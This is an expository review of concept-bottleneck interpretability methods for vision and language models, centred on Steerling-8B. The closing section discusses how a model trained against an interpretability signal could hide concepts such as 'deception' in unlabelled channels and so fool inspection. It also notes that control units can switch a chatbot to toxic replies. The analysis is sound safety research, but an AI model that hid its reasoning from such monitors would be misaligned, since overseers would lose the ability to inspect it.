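Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *ANYBOTTLE*, start with a large autoencoder and select the units needed for one task. A second network, the teacher, first learns the task from the same image features without a bottleneck. In each round, the method fits the teacher's outputs as well as it can with the concepts chosen so far and computes the remaining error $R$. It looks for candidates in parts of the images that matter to the teacher but not yet to the bottleneck, and adds the one with the highest score

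$$s_j = \frac{\|c_j^\top R\|}{\|c_j\|}$$

where $c_j$ lists the values of concept $j$ for all training images. This is close to orthogonal matching pursuit, except that it explains the teacher's outputs for a whole dataset instead of the vector of one photograph.

| Task | Classes | Concepts selected | Accuracy relative to teacher, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten easily distinguished classes | 10 | 34 | +0.3 |
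| Dog breeds | 10 | 37 | −1.8 |
| Animals and machines | 20 | 76 | −0.3 |
| Machines | 15 | 110 | +0.3 |
| Flowers | 102 | 166 | +1.1 |
| Skin lesions | 7 | 447 | −2.2 |

These are totals for the whole task, so they are not comparable with an NEC of 5, which allows every class its own five concepts. The flower model has fewer than two concepts per class, so its classes must share them. The number of classes is a poor guide to how many concepts a task needs. Stammer and colleagues attribute the high number for skin lesions to the difficulty of the task and a weak teacher.

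Selecting concepts by score required 145 on average and put accuracy 0.4 points below the teacher. Selecting them at random required 231 and put accuracy 2.1 points below, but nearly all of that loss came from the skin lesion task. On the other five tasks, random selection was about as accurate as selection by score but used roughly twice as many concepts. The images that activated each randomly chosen concept also had less in common, so selecting by score mainly makes the list shorter and easier to understand.

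The method can also use fewer concepts for easy images. During the final training, it repeatedly cuts the list at a random point and trains the predictor using only the concepts before the cut. In use, the model adds concepts in order until it is confident enough. It needed two concepts to recognise a gorilla with 90 per cent confidence and 14 to recognise a polar bear with 95 per cent. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) also orders concepts so that the first few are usable alone, but it ranks a given list before training. Its ranking favours concepts that predict the class and overlap little with those already ranked.

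For sorting news articles by topic, 94 concepts gave 90.4 per cent accuracy, the same as a linear classifier on all 31,477 active units of the autoencoder. But the method selects concepts that reproduce the teacher's answers, even when those answers rely on irrelevant cues. If the teacher recognises hawks by the grass behind them, "grass" will probably be on the list. Stammer and colleagues recommend that people check the automatically generated names for such shortcuts, which is feasible with 34 concepts but not with thousands.

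## Concept layers added to trained language models

In text, a concept can depend on several words together. The word "zero" alone doesn't indicate whether a restaurant review is favourable, but "zero complaints" does. Generating text also requires many more concepts than classifying it. A few hundred are enough to sort news into four topics, but choosing the next token involves grammar, spelling, names, tone and facts, and nobody has a short list of concepts that covers all of them. Researchers who add concept layers to trained language models have therefore mostly worked on classification, or given the model a second path for information the named concepts don't cover.

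These models are transformers, which compute a vector for every token at every layer. Each layer adds its output to the vector it received. This running sum is called the residual stream, and it lets information bypass individual layers.

### Classifying texts with a few hundred concepts

In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) put a bottleneck on top of existing language models and called the result CB-LLM. They tested it on sentences from film reviews, Yelp reviews, news items in four topics (AG News) and encyclopaedia entries in 14 categories (DBpedia).

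ChatGPT first lists typical features of each class, such as "Overpriced" for negative reviews, giving 208 to 476 concepts per collection. A sentence-embedding model then turns every concept and every text into a vector, and their dot product is the concept's score $S_j(x)$. This took about 1.7 hours for 560,000 encyclopaedia entries, while labelling just 1,000 of them with a language model took 8.8 hours. Next comes a correction:

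$$S'_j(x) = \begin{cases} S_j(x) & \text{if } S_j(x) > 0 \text{ and concept } j \text{ belongs to the class of } x \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Sun and colleagues train the language model and a new concept layer together to reproduce the corrected scores. Finally, they replace negative concept values with zero and train a linear predictor with the elastic-net penalty described in the previous section.

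The correction can remove true information. For example, a negative review might praise the lobster tails but complain about the price. If "Amazing flavors" is on the list for positive reviews, its label becomes 0 even though the review contains that praise. The corrected labels also reveal the class, because only concepts from the right class can have non-zero values. A layer that reproduced these labels perfectly would therefore already have solved the task. The table shows accuracy when the starting model is RoBERTa, a small language model.

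| Model | Films | Yelp | News | Encyclopaedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB-LLM without correction | 90.1% | 93.1% | 90.1% | 98.3% |
| CB-LLM with correction | 94.1% | 98.1% | 94.5% | 99.3% |
| Bottleneck with labels from a language model | 92.7% | 95.3% | 89.7% | 98.4% |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa, no concepts | 94.6% | 97.8% | 95.1% | 99.2% |

Sun and colleagues attribute the gain from the correction to better concept labels. Class information in the labels could produce the same gain, and accuracy cannot distinguish the two explanations. They also write that CB-LLM clearly outperforms the third model even without correction. In this table it does so only for news, but with GPT-2 as the starting model it does so for all four collections. The third model was also at a disadvantage because it had concept labels for only 1,000 texts per collection.

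In a human study, online workers saw the texts that most activated a unit and rated from 1 to 5 how well they matched its concept. CB-LLM averaged 4.12 and the bottleneck with language-model labels averaged 2.75, but both scored 3.47 on film reviews. The top texts for one film-review unit, "Clever and unexpected humor", include a complaint about humour that relies on knees in the crotch, so the unit seems to respond to talk of humour whether or not the humour is clever. When workers compared the two models' explanations of individual predictions, they preferred CB-LLM's half of the time.

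Sun and colleagues also removed the "Overpriced" unit from the Yelp model, which changed 2,726 predictions from negative to positive. According to a separate language model, 79 per cent of those reviews complained of high prices, so the unit affects predictions roughly as its name suggests. They call the removal "unlearning", but it only stops the predictor from using that unit, and the layers below can still represent high prices.

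### Generating text with an unlabelled path

For generation, Sun and colleagues started from Llama 3 with 8 billion weights and used each collection's classes as the concepts. The news model thus has just four concept units, one per topic. An unlabelled layer runs beside them, and a final linear layer computes the logits for all possible next tokens from both:

$$z = W_c\,c + W_u\,u$$

Here $c$ holds the concept values and $u$ holds the unlabelled values. As in other models with an unlabelled channel, the concept units could end up with almost no influence.

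To prevent this, a linear classifier tries to predict the concept from $u$ during training. The classifier learns to be accurate, while the unlabelled layer learns to make it undecided by minimising

$$L_e = \sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the classifier's probability for concept $k$. With four topics, a guess of 97 per cent for one and 1 per cent for each of the others gives −0.17, and an even spread gives the minimum, −1.39. Training also includes the concept loss, the usual loss for predicting the next token, and a sparsity penalty on $W_c$. The classifier is not part of the finished model.

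To test steering, Sun and colleagues set one concept to 100 and the others to 0, had the model generate 100 tokens without a prompt, and used a separate classifier to check whether the text belonged to the chosen class. They measured fluency by the text's perplexity under the original Llama 3. A perplexity of 13 means that Llama 3's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 13 equally likely tokens.

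| | Films | Yelp | News | Encyclopaedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering, expected from guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% | 7% |
| Steering, no adversarial training | 57% | 69% | 52% | 21% |
| Steering, adversarial training | 82% | 95% | 85% | 76% |
| Perplexity, fine-tuned Llama 3 | 84.7 | 6.6 | 12.5 | 41.5 |
| Perplexity, no adversarial training | 59.2 | 12.4 | 17.9 | 35.1 |
| Perplexity, adversarial training | 116.2 | 13.0 | 18.3 | 37.6 |

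Adversarial training greatly improved steering in every collection. The concept units also classified existing texts to within one percentage point of a model fine-tuned for that task. But the study doesn't compare steering with simpler methods, such as prompting an ordinary model to write sports news.

Across the three language models Sun and colleagues tested, CB-LLM had a higher perplexity than the ordinary fine-tuned model in 10 of 12 comparisons. On Yelp its perplexity was nearly twice as high, and most of that increase was present without adversarial training. Sun and colleagues consider the differences unimportant because incoherent text can reach a perplexity of about 500.

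A linear classifier can still miss information in the unlabelled path, as in the earlier example where only the size of an unlabelled value revealed the hooked bill. Suppose $u$ is 2 or −2 in sports texts and 1 or −1 in others. If "goal" has the logit $u$, "match" has $-u$ and a single alternative has 0, the combined probability of the two sports words is 88 per cent in sports texts and 76 per cent elsewhere. The size of $u$ affects this probability even though the final layer is linear, because the conversion of logits into probabilities is nonlinear.

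In a chatbot version, two units detect harmless and harmful requests, and two more control whether the reply is harmless or toxic. Detection was 99.96 per cent accurate, and the replies followed the chosen setting 91 per cent of the time. Anyone who can set the control units can therefore also make the chatbot produce toxic replies.

### Projecting onto concepts and back

CB-LLM replaces a model's final layer. Bidusa and Markovitch (2025), in *Concept Layers*, instead insert concepts between two existing layers and then return to the model's own format, so that other software can keep using its output. They feed a text about each concept, such as its name, through the first part of the model and scale the resulting vector to length 1. These vectors form the rows of a matrix $M$. An activation vector $l$ then becomes

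$$c = M l, \qquad \hat l = M^{\dagger} c$$

where $M^{\dagger}$ is the pseudo-inverse, which finds the shortest vector with the given concept values.

For example, let "sports" have the direction (1, 0, 0) and "politics" the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0). The activation vector (3, 1, 2) has a sports value of 3 and a politics value of 2.6, and the rebuilt vector is (3, 1, 0). The third entry is lost because both directions are 0 there. Setting politics to 0 while keeping sports at 3 gives (3, −2.25, 0). The second entry has to be negative to cancel the 1.8 that the first entry adds to the politics value, and the later layers may never have received such a vector in training.

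Bidusa and Markovitch tested a six-layer sentence encoder, reducing its vectors from 384 numbers to 100 concepts. The concepts came from a search through Wikipedia's categories, which started from the most general category and added subcategories on which the texts differed more than on the parent category. They trained the later layers to adapt to the missing information by reproducing the original model's vectors at each stage, and kept the earlier layers fixed so that the concept directions remained valid.

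With concepts chosen from general text and a newly trained classifier on top, accuracy barely changed. It went from 91.6 to 91.8 per cent on news and from 90.8 to 90.4 per cent on Yelp. Keeping the classifier trained on the original model lowered Yelp accuracy to 87.7 per cent. Choosing concepts from Yelp reviews and including those reviews in the training raised it to 89.5 per cent.

These results don't depend on whether the names are right, as with random words in image models, because any other 100 directions spanning the same space would give the same rebuilt vectors. The choice of directions does matter for interventions, for which Bidusa and Markovitch offer a short proof of concept.

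### Concepts at several depths

A concept layer near the output can show that a model has classified a comment as insulting, but not how the earlier layers reached that result. If the model misclassifies criticism of an idea as an attack on a person, an engineer can correct the final value without learning where the error arose. Bidusa and Markovitch also tried two concept layers in one model, which makes it possible to inspect the computation at a second point with little change in accuracy.

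*Gated Concept Adapters* (Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor, 2026) describes an emotion-recognition model that extracts concepts from many layers at once. A small module at each of 12 layers turns every token's vector into 56 concept values. Gates between 0 and 1 then reduce some of these values, and a weighted average over the tokens gives one set of values per layer. For each emotion, the predictor assigns a weight to each layer and applies a linear classifier. If a layer's weight is 0.5, a concept's value is 2 and the classifier's weight for that concept is 1.5, the concept adds 0.5 × 2 × 1.5 = 1.5 to the emotion's score.

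Training uses no concept labels, and language models name the dimensions afterwards. Penalties encourage few active values and discourage duplicate dimensions. Unlike in CB-LLM, values can be negative, and a negative value with a negative weight counts as evidence for an emotion. A single name may therefore fit only one end of a dimension.

The loss in accuracy depended on the task. For 28 emotions in short online comments, the average F1 score per emotion fell from 0.523 for ordinary RoBERTa to 0.459. The loss averaged 0.124 for emotions with fewer than 100 test examples and 0.029 for the most common ones. Fine-tuning RoBERTa first, freezing it and then adding the modules gave an average F1 of 0.509. On a collection of almost two million comments, the score for detecting toxicity was 0.708, compared with 0.716 without concepts.

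On news, the model reached 94.4 per cent accuracy, about the same as CB-LLM's 94.5 in a single run. CB-LLM's concepts were much more closely tied to individual topics, with a purity score of 0.82 compared with 0.51. One would expect this difference if the correction step trains CB-LLM's concepts on class information.

Ranjbar and colleagues tested whether predictions depend on the concepts by setting the ten strongest supporting values to zero. This lowered the probability of the selected emotion by 0.28 on average, while removing ten random values lowered it by 0.001. Some of this difference is expected, because they chose the ten values by their contribution to the score. The drop was larger, at 0.37, in a version trained without the concept penalties. The penalties did reduce duplication between dimensions, lowering their average correlation from 0.24 to 0.18.

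The names are less reliable than the predictions. In an automatic check of 300 dimensions, with no human reviewers, 65 per cent of the names met the strict standard for matching the example texts. One dimension named "Politics" responded mostly to sports injuries and football clubs.

Predicting words is much harder, as a test with missing verbs showed. The model, based on the 7-billion-weight Qwen2, used 768 concept values and selected each verb from the full vocabulary. The right word was among its top ten predictions 80.9 per cent of the time, compared with 86.8 per cent without concepts. It did slightly better than the ordinary version on auxiliary verbs such as "been", but worse on other verbs. In "we do not want to … hateful", for example, it ranked "be" above the original "sound". Ranjbar and colleagues did not test the method on longer generated texts.

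Even with modules at 12 depths, each layer still receives the unmodified vectors of the residual stream. The concept values determine the final answer, but the modules don't show how the values at one layer lead to those at the next.

### Codes without labels

Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, change the computation inside every layer, without choosing any concepts. They replace an activation vector with the sum of a few vectors, called codes, from a learned list:

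$$a \;\rightarrow\; \sum_{i \in S} c_i$$

$S$ contains the $k$ codes with the highest cosine similarity to $a$. The choice doesn't depend on the length of $a$, so (1, 2) and (10, 20) get the same codes. Unlike an ordinary concept value, a code therefore can't carry extra information through small differences in strength, though combinations of codes can still carry it. Training combines the usual language-model loss with a penalty that keeps the sum of the codes close to the original vector.

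Their clearest test used sequences of two-digit numbers, in which only ten numbers could follow each of the 100 possible numbers. They trained a small transformer with one active code at each position in each of its codebooks. Some codes came to represent particular numbers, with an average precision of 97.1 per cent, compared with 70.5 per cent for the best-matching single units. Replacing these codes in the later layers made the model continue as if it had read a different number. But only 64 per cent of the steps this model generated followed the rules, compared with 97 per cent for the original model. With 128 active codes, the figure rose to 96 per cent, but there were many more codes to interpret.

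For ordinary text, Tamkin and colleagues used a 24-layer model with 410 million weights. They added codes to its attention heads, which gather information from other tokens, and kept eight active per head. This lowered the model's next-token accuracy from 50.5 per cent to 46.7 per cent, about the same as an ordinary model with 160 million weights. People can guess what a code represents by reading texts that activate it, then test the guess by switching the code on and looking at the output. For example, switching on codes that had activated on text about dragons produced stories about dragons.

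The codes replace each part's output before it enters the residual stream, so the stream still mixes contributions from many layers. Gao and colleagues note that it is still an open question how the method behaves in larger language models.

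## Steerling-8B: concept supervision during pretraining

Researchers added concepts to the models in the previous section after those models had already learned language. Guide Labs instead trained Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, on concept labels from the start. Madsen and colleagues expect this to work better because pretraining shapes a model's representations and later training has to rearrange them. The labels come from Atlas, described earlier, which has 33,732 concepts. All the figures below are the company's own.

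Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in masked tokens instead of always predicting the next one. It generates text in blocks of 64 tokens. Each block starts fully masked, and the model repeatedly fills in the position it is most confident about. A token can depend on everything in its own block and on all earlier blocks. Madsen and colleagues chose this design partly because a concept often spans several tokens. Masking can also help measure how much a word in the prompt matters, because the model was trained on masked text and can handle a missing word.

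### One vector in three parts

In an ordinary language model, a linear layer turns the last hidden state $h$ at each position into scores for all possible tokens. Steerling-8B first splits $h$ into known concepts, unknown concepts and a remainder:

$$\bar h = \hat k + \hat u + \varepsilon, \qquad \hat k = \sum_i k_i K_i, \qquad \hat u = \sum_j u_j U_j, \qquad \varepsilon = h - \hat k - \hat u$$

Each known concept has a value $k_i$ between 0 and 1, which a small network computes from $h$, and a learned vector $K_i$ as long as $h$. The 101,196 unknown concepts work the same way but have no labels. If $W_y$ holds the output layer's weights for token $y$, the token's logit is

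$$\ell_y = \sum_i k_i\,K_i \cdot W_y + \sum_j u_j\,U_j \cdot W_y + \varepsilon \cdot W_y$$

so one can calculate exactly how much each concept adds. In the final model, only the 32 highest known values and the 128 highest unknown values count at each position, which limits the list to 160 concepts.

Suppose $h$ is (3, 1) and the known concept "tenancy law" has a value of 0.5 and the vector (2, 0). A single unknown concept has a value of 0.8 and the vector (0, 1). Then $\hat k$ is (1, 0), $\hat u$ is (0, 0.8) and the remainder is (2, 0.2). If the output weights for "lease" are (1, 0.5), the three parts add 1, 0.4 and 2.1 to its logit, for a total of 3.5.

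### Why the exact sum does not restrict the model

The remainder is whatever the concepts leave over, so adding it back gives

$$\bar h = \hat k + \hat u + (h - \hat k - \hat u) = h$$

When the remainder is included, the output layer receives the same vector as in an ordinary model. In the example, reversing the vector for "tenancy law" to (−2, 0) changes the concept's contribution to "lease" to −1, but the remainder's contribution rises to 4.1, so the logit is still 3.5. The sum is equally exact for any set of concept vectors, including random ones.

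For the same reason, an edit works only if the remainder stays fixed. Setting "tenancy law" to zero then lowers the logit to 2.5. If the model recalculated the remainder after the edit, the logit would return to 3.5. The concepts also cancel out of the language-model loss, so that loss can't train them as long as gradients flow through an intact remainder.

Any restriction has to come from how Guide Labs trains the model. One measure, dropout, sets random parts of the remainder to zero during training. The dropout rate was 0.1 in pretraining, on 1.2 trillion tokens, and 0.3 in mid-training, a second stage on another 150 billion. Where the remainder is missing, the model has to predict the token from the concepts, although these include the unknown ones.

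*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes an earlier version of the design that had no remainder, so every prediction had to go through concepts. Madsen and colleagues kept a remainder because leaving it out reduced performance too much. However, Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that removing the remainder had only a small effect on several benchmarks. These findings can both be true, because benchmarks with a few possible answers may demand less of the model than predicting every token of a text, and removing the remainder from a finished model is a different test from training without one.

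The released model keeps the remainder when it generates text, and it probably has to. To save memory, Guide Labs stores the unknown concept vectors as a product of two smaller matrices, which confines all 101,196 of them to a 256-dimensional subspace of a 4,096-dimensional space. The known concepts add at most 32 more dimensions at each position. Information in the other dimensions can reach the output only through the remainder.

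### The four losses

The first loss is the usual error in predicting masked tokens, calculated from $\bar h$.

The second is the concept loss. Atlas labels whole chunks of text, while the model gives every token its own concept values. To compare the two, the loss treats the values as independent probabilities and calculates the chance that the concept occurs at one masked token or more:

$$k_c^{\text{chunk}} = 1 - \prod_{t}(1 - k_{c,t})$$

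For three tokens with values of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.2, this is $1 - 0.9 \times 0.4 \times 0.8 = 0.712$. If Atlas assigned the concept to the chunk, the loss for this concept is $-\ln 0.712$, or 0.34. Raising the middle value to 0.95 reduces the loss to 0.04, so one token with a high value is enough for a low loss. But a hundred tokens with values of 0.01 also give a combined value of 0.63, so the labels can't show whether the model has found the right token.

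The concept loss in both descriptions is an ordinary yes-or-no loss that counts a missing label as 0, although Ismail and colleagues write that a missing label means "unknown" rather than "absent". If Atlas fails to label a concept that is present, training therefore pushes the model to predict that it is absent.

The third loss trains the unknown concepts to reconstruct what the known ones should leave over. Let $\hat k^{\text{GT}}$ be the sum of the vectors of all concepts that Atlas assigned to the chunk. The loss is then

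$$L_{\text{rec}} = \text{mean}\,\big\|\hat u - (h - \hat k^{\text{GT}})\big\|^2$$

The fourth, the independence loss, penalises covariance between the entries of $\hat k$ and those of $\hat u$. Covariance measures only linear relationships, and as an earlier section showed, two uncorrelated values can still determine each other.

These last two losses adjust only the part of the network that computes the unknown concepts, so they can't make the layers below express more through the known concepts. That depends mainly on the concept loss, and on the language-model loss when part of the remainder is missing.

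### From true labels to predicted ones

Early in training, the model's concept values are little better than guesses, so training randomly replaces $\hat k$ with $\hat k^{\text{GT}}$. The probability of replacement starts at 1, falls to 0.5 during pretraining, and falls to 0 during mid-training. The replacement also works against leakage, as in Koh and colleagues' independent training.

Training can similarly replace the unknown part with $h - \hat k^{\text{GT}}$. When it replaces both parts, the replacements sum to $h$, so at first the model learns much like an ordinary one.

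In the last third of pretraining, the independence loss rose sharply, meaning that the known and unknown parts overlapped more. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the growing reliance on predicted concepts, together with a schedule that masked more and more of the text, up to 80 per cent. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by about a quarter from their peak during the same run. Mid-training returned to varied amounts of masking and added a second independence penalty, between the known concepts and the remainder.

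### Loss at larger scale

To measure how concepts affect the loss, Madsen and colleagues trained next-token prediction models and diffusion models like Steerling-8B in many sizes, both with and without concepts. For each amount of computation $C$, they estimated the lowest loss that any model size could reach, then fitted a curve proportional to $C^{\alpha}$. They used a separate fit to estimate the limit that the loss approaches with unlimited model size and data.

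| Model | Exponent $\alpha$ | Change in loss with ten times the computation | Estimated limit (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | −0.060 | −12.9% | 1.86 (1.52–1.93) |
| Next token, with concepts | −0.070 | −14.9% | 1.19 (0.49–1.59) |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | −11.5% | 2.66 (1.95–2.84) |
| Diffusion, with concepts | −0.072 | −15.3% | 1.94 (0.14–2.47) |

Madsen and colleagues describe the effect of the concepts as a small, fixed offset in the exponents. If the exponents really differ, the gap in loss between the models changes with scale, and here it would change in favour of the concept models, which would eventually outperform the others. They also give a more likely explanation, which is that the concept list has the same length in every model. The concept module therefore makes up about 89 per cent of the smallest model and 4 per cent of Steerling-8B. This puts the smallest concept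 models at an unusual disadvantage and makes the improvement with size look steeper than it is.

The experiments also cover a narrower range of computation than the three orders of magnitude the paper mentions. The budgets it lists for them run from $6 \times 10^{18}$ to $3.1 \times 10^{20}$ operations, a factor of about 50. Steerling-8B used $7.6 \times 10^{22}$ operations, nearly 250 times the largest of these budgets.

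Over that distance, the fit that includes a limit predicted a loss of 2.61, and the measured loss was slightly worse, at 2.72. A simple power law would have predicted about 2.25. The forecast was respectable, and it shows that concept models roughly follow their own trend. Measuring how much the concepts hurt performance at this size would require a second 8-billion-weight model trained on the same text without them. The closest evidence comes from Ismail and colleagues, who compared smaller models with and without concepts at three sizes and found nearly the same average accuracy on five benchmarks throughout training.

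### Four measures of interpretability

Madsen and colleagues measured four properties of Steerling-8B after pretraining, after mid-training and after further training to follow instructions.

| Measure | Pretraining | Mid-training | Instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |
| Concept contribution (0 to 1) | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
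| Concept alignment (1 to 5) | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

The concept loss is small because it is averaged over 33,732 concepts, nearly all of them absent from any given chunk. If each chunk had ten labels, a model that ignored the text and gave every concept the same probability could reach a loss of 0.0027. More informatively, Guide Labs reports in the release announcement that texts with a known concept rank above texts without it 96.2 per cent of the time. The reference labels presumably come from Atlas, so this figure would measure agreement with Atlas rather than with people.

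The independence loss depends on the vectors' lengths as well as on how they are related. Halving both $\hat k$ and $\hat u$ would cut the loss to a sixteenth without separating them any further. This makes it hard to say how good a loss of 1.546 is, or how bad the later rise to 2.863 is.

Concept contribution is meant to show how much of a prediction comes from the concepts:

$$\frac{|\hat k \cdot W_y| + |\hat u \cdot W_y|}{|\hat k \cdot W_y| + |\hat u \cdot W_y| + |\varepsilon \cdot W_y|}$$

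The formula pools known and unknown concepts, so the share from known concepts can't be determined from the average of 0.876. A known part of 0.1, an unknown part of 8.7 and a remainder of 1.2 would give 0.88, and swapping the known and unknown parts would give the same score. The formula also ignores signs. If the known part adds 4, the unknown part subtracts 4 and the remainder adds 1, the score is 0.89, even though the logit equals the remainder.

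Concept alignment compares a concept's name with the tokens whose logits it raises most. A language model, Mistral-Small, rates the match, giving a 3 if the tokens partly fit the name and a 4 if they mostly do. The same model wrote the original tags for Atlas. The measure also covers only a concept's effect on the output, so a concept called "tenancy law" could raise the logits of "lease" and "landlord" and still become active in texts about something else.

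All four measures improved with computation in the small models, and Madsen and colleagues conclude that larger models become easier to understand. But the fits are modest. Computation alone explained between 49 and 75 per cent of the variation between models, and the estimated limit for alignment in diffusion models could lie anywhere from 3.8 to 5. Steerling-8B's independence loss was 1.55, which was better than the 2.16 predicted by the fit based on computation but worse than the 0.62 predicted by a second fit, which used model size and training tokens separately and matched the small models better.

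During Steerling-8B's pretraining, contribution rose from 0.62 to 0.85, but alignment peaked near 4 in the first third and then declined.

### What the unknown concepts contain

People can try to name an unknown concept after training by looking at the tokens it raises most. In Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026), examples include British spellings, the word "you" in six languages, and broken Unicode characters. A coherence score calculated from the model's own vectors was mostly between 0.20 and 0.30 for unknown concepts and between 0.35 and 0.45 for known ones. A language model rated both groups about equally clear, usually 7 or 8 out of 10.

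So some of the unknown concepts describe regularities that people would be unlikely to list in advance. But like the units of a sparse autoencoder, they are named only after training, so a name may describe its concept poorly.

### Benchmarks

Madsen and colleagues compared Steerling-8B with open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much computation. The table shows average scores as percentages. Most figures for the other models come from their developers or from other published comparisons.

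| Model | Before instruction training (7 tests) | After (6 tests) |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The paper says Steerling-8B comes within about 10 per cent of the other models' average. That is roughly right for the first column, where the average is 57.8, but in the second column Steerling-8B is 26 per cent below the average of 45.4. LLaDA is perhaps the fairest comparison, because it is also a diffusion model, and it scored far higher in both columns.

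These results don't isolate the effect of the concepts, because Steerling-8B also had less computation and different data, and its first masking schedule had hurt its performance somewhat. Mid-training repaired much of that damage, raising its scores from 29.8 to 46.4 per cent on MMLU and from 14.0 to 44.4 per cent on a test of school mathematics.

### Steering with a concept's own vector

To steer the model towards a concept $c$, Madsen and colleagues add the concept's vector, scaled to length 1, to the hidden state at every masked position:

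$$h_t^{(l)} \leftarrow h_t^{(l)} + \gamma\, \frac{K_c}{\|K_c\|}$$

They do this at every layer from a chosen layer $l$ onwards. They set the strength $\gamma$ separately for each concept, so that the largest direct effect on any token's logit is the same for every concept. The exact sum can't be used to predict the effects of this kind of steering, because the vector passes through further layers before it reaches the concept module.

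To suppress a concept, the method removes only its positive contributions to the logits. Suppose a concept adds 2 to the logit of "publisher" and subtracts 1 from that of "breakpoint". Subtracting the whole concept would lower the first logit by 2 but raise the second by 1, and unrelated words could then dominate the text.

In a test with 72 concepts, a language model gave each text two scores from 0 to 2, one for how strongly it expressed the concept and one for how well it was written. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two averages, which is low when either average is low.

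| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Pretrained, concept described in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Pretrained, steered | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Mid-trained, steered | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Steering expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting did, but produced worse text. For about a third of the concepts, the concept's value stayed near zero no matter how strongly the researchers injected its vector. They attribute both problems to the absence of injected vectors during pretraining.

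Mid-training therefore included four short phases that trained the model to respond to steering. One added loss raised the concept's value wherever the researchers injected its vector, and another raised the probability of words typical of the concept. A comparison of two 10-billion-token runs suggests that these phases mainly improved the quality of the writing, which rose from 0.989 to 1.139, while the concept score rose only from 1.208 to 1.244. Scores on five benchmarks hardly changed. After the full mid-training, steering was about as good overall as prompting had been before mid-training. Prompting may also have improved, so this doesn't show that steering now matches prompting.

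The combined score also hides differences between texts. If half the texts scored 2 for the concept and 0 for quality, and the other half scored the reverse, both averages and the combined score would be 1, even though every text failed on one measure. When Madsen and colleagues calculated the harmonic mean for each text first, the mid-trained model's average was 0.963 instead of 1.148.

*Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) reports a larger test with 100 concepts and 20 prompts for each. A Mistral-based judge gave the steered texts an average concept score of 0.783, compared with 0.015 without steering, but quality fell from 1.633 to 1.371. The results table has no row for prompting, the comparison one would most like to see.

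Guide Labs also tried concept control on harmful requests. In its *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026), the share of requests that led to a harmful answer fell from 80 to 29 per cent. One of the two techniques suppresses the concepts that were active in harmful answers. The other overwrites the model's concept values with those of the sentence "I cannot help with that". The resulting refusal is unsurprising, and this technique would work even if the concepts had the wrong names. The test used only harmful requests, so it doesn't measure how often the same control would block harmless ones. Guide Labs claims a better result than fine-tuning on 10,000 examples, but the fine-tuned model was a version of LLaMA, so the two are hard to compare.

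### On the path to the output

Madsen and colleagues call a model inherently interpretable for a particular kind of explanation if it meets five conditions:

- *Nativeness*: the variables in the explanation take part in computing the output.
- *Agreement*: the explanation correctly predicts what happens when someone changes those variables.
- *Validity*: training has prepared the model for such changes.
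- *Interpretation*: the description of each variable is accurate.
- *Coverage*: the variables account for a large enough part of the prediction, and the explanation states what is left over.

They do not claim that the whole network becomes understandable. At best, the concept module shows which concepts support a word, but the layers below it remain as opaque as before.

A forum post about the release, also titled *Steerling-8B*, doubts even that. It compares the method to "The Most Forbidden Technique", a nickname for training a model on the same signal that people use to inspect it. Such training can teach a model to produce the expected signal without changing what the signal was supposed to reveal. The post suggests that Steerling-8B could look interpretable while the listed concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. It is a few sentences long and reports no tests.

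The strict version of this worry is wrong. A known concept with a non-zero contribution is a term in the sum that gives the logit, so changing its value while the rest stays fixed changes the logit by exactly the calculated amount. This is the advantage over a probe, which can detect a concept that the network never uses. Nativeness and agreement hold for these edits.

But they would also hold for the reversed "tenancy law" vector, or for random vectors with random names. The layers below can determine the next word first, and the module then divides the finished result into parts. Being on the path guarantees that a concept has some effect, but not that its name describes it or that the named concepts matter much to the prediction. Madsen and colleagues accept the first point, noting that a concept named "sports" could carry hidden information about gender and still meet the first three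 conditions.

The case for Steerling-8B therefore depends on interpretation and coverage, where the evidence is more mixed. Concept detection works well by Atlas's standards, and injecting a concept's vector usually produces text on the right subject. The contribution score gives too little information about the named concepts to establish coverage. A better test would remove the unknown concepts and the remainder and measure how well the model predicts text from the known concepts alone. Another test would swap the known parts of two passages and check whether the predicted words change to match.

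How much the objection matters also depends on what the training rewards. Atlas labels describe the text, and training on them does not obviously reward hiding that a passage is about tenancy law. That could change if models are rewarded or penalised for the concepts they use, which Madsen and colleagues mention as future work. A model penalised for using "deception" could learn to deceive less, or it could learn to move the same information into the unknown concepts or the remainder. The list of known concepts would show the same drop in "deception" in both cases.
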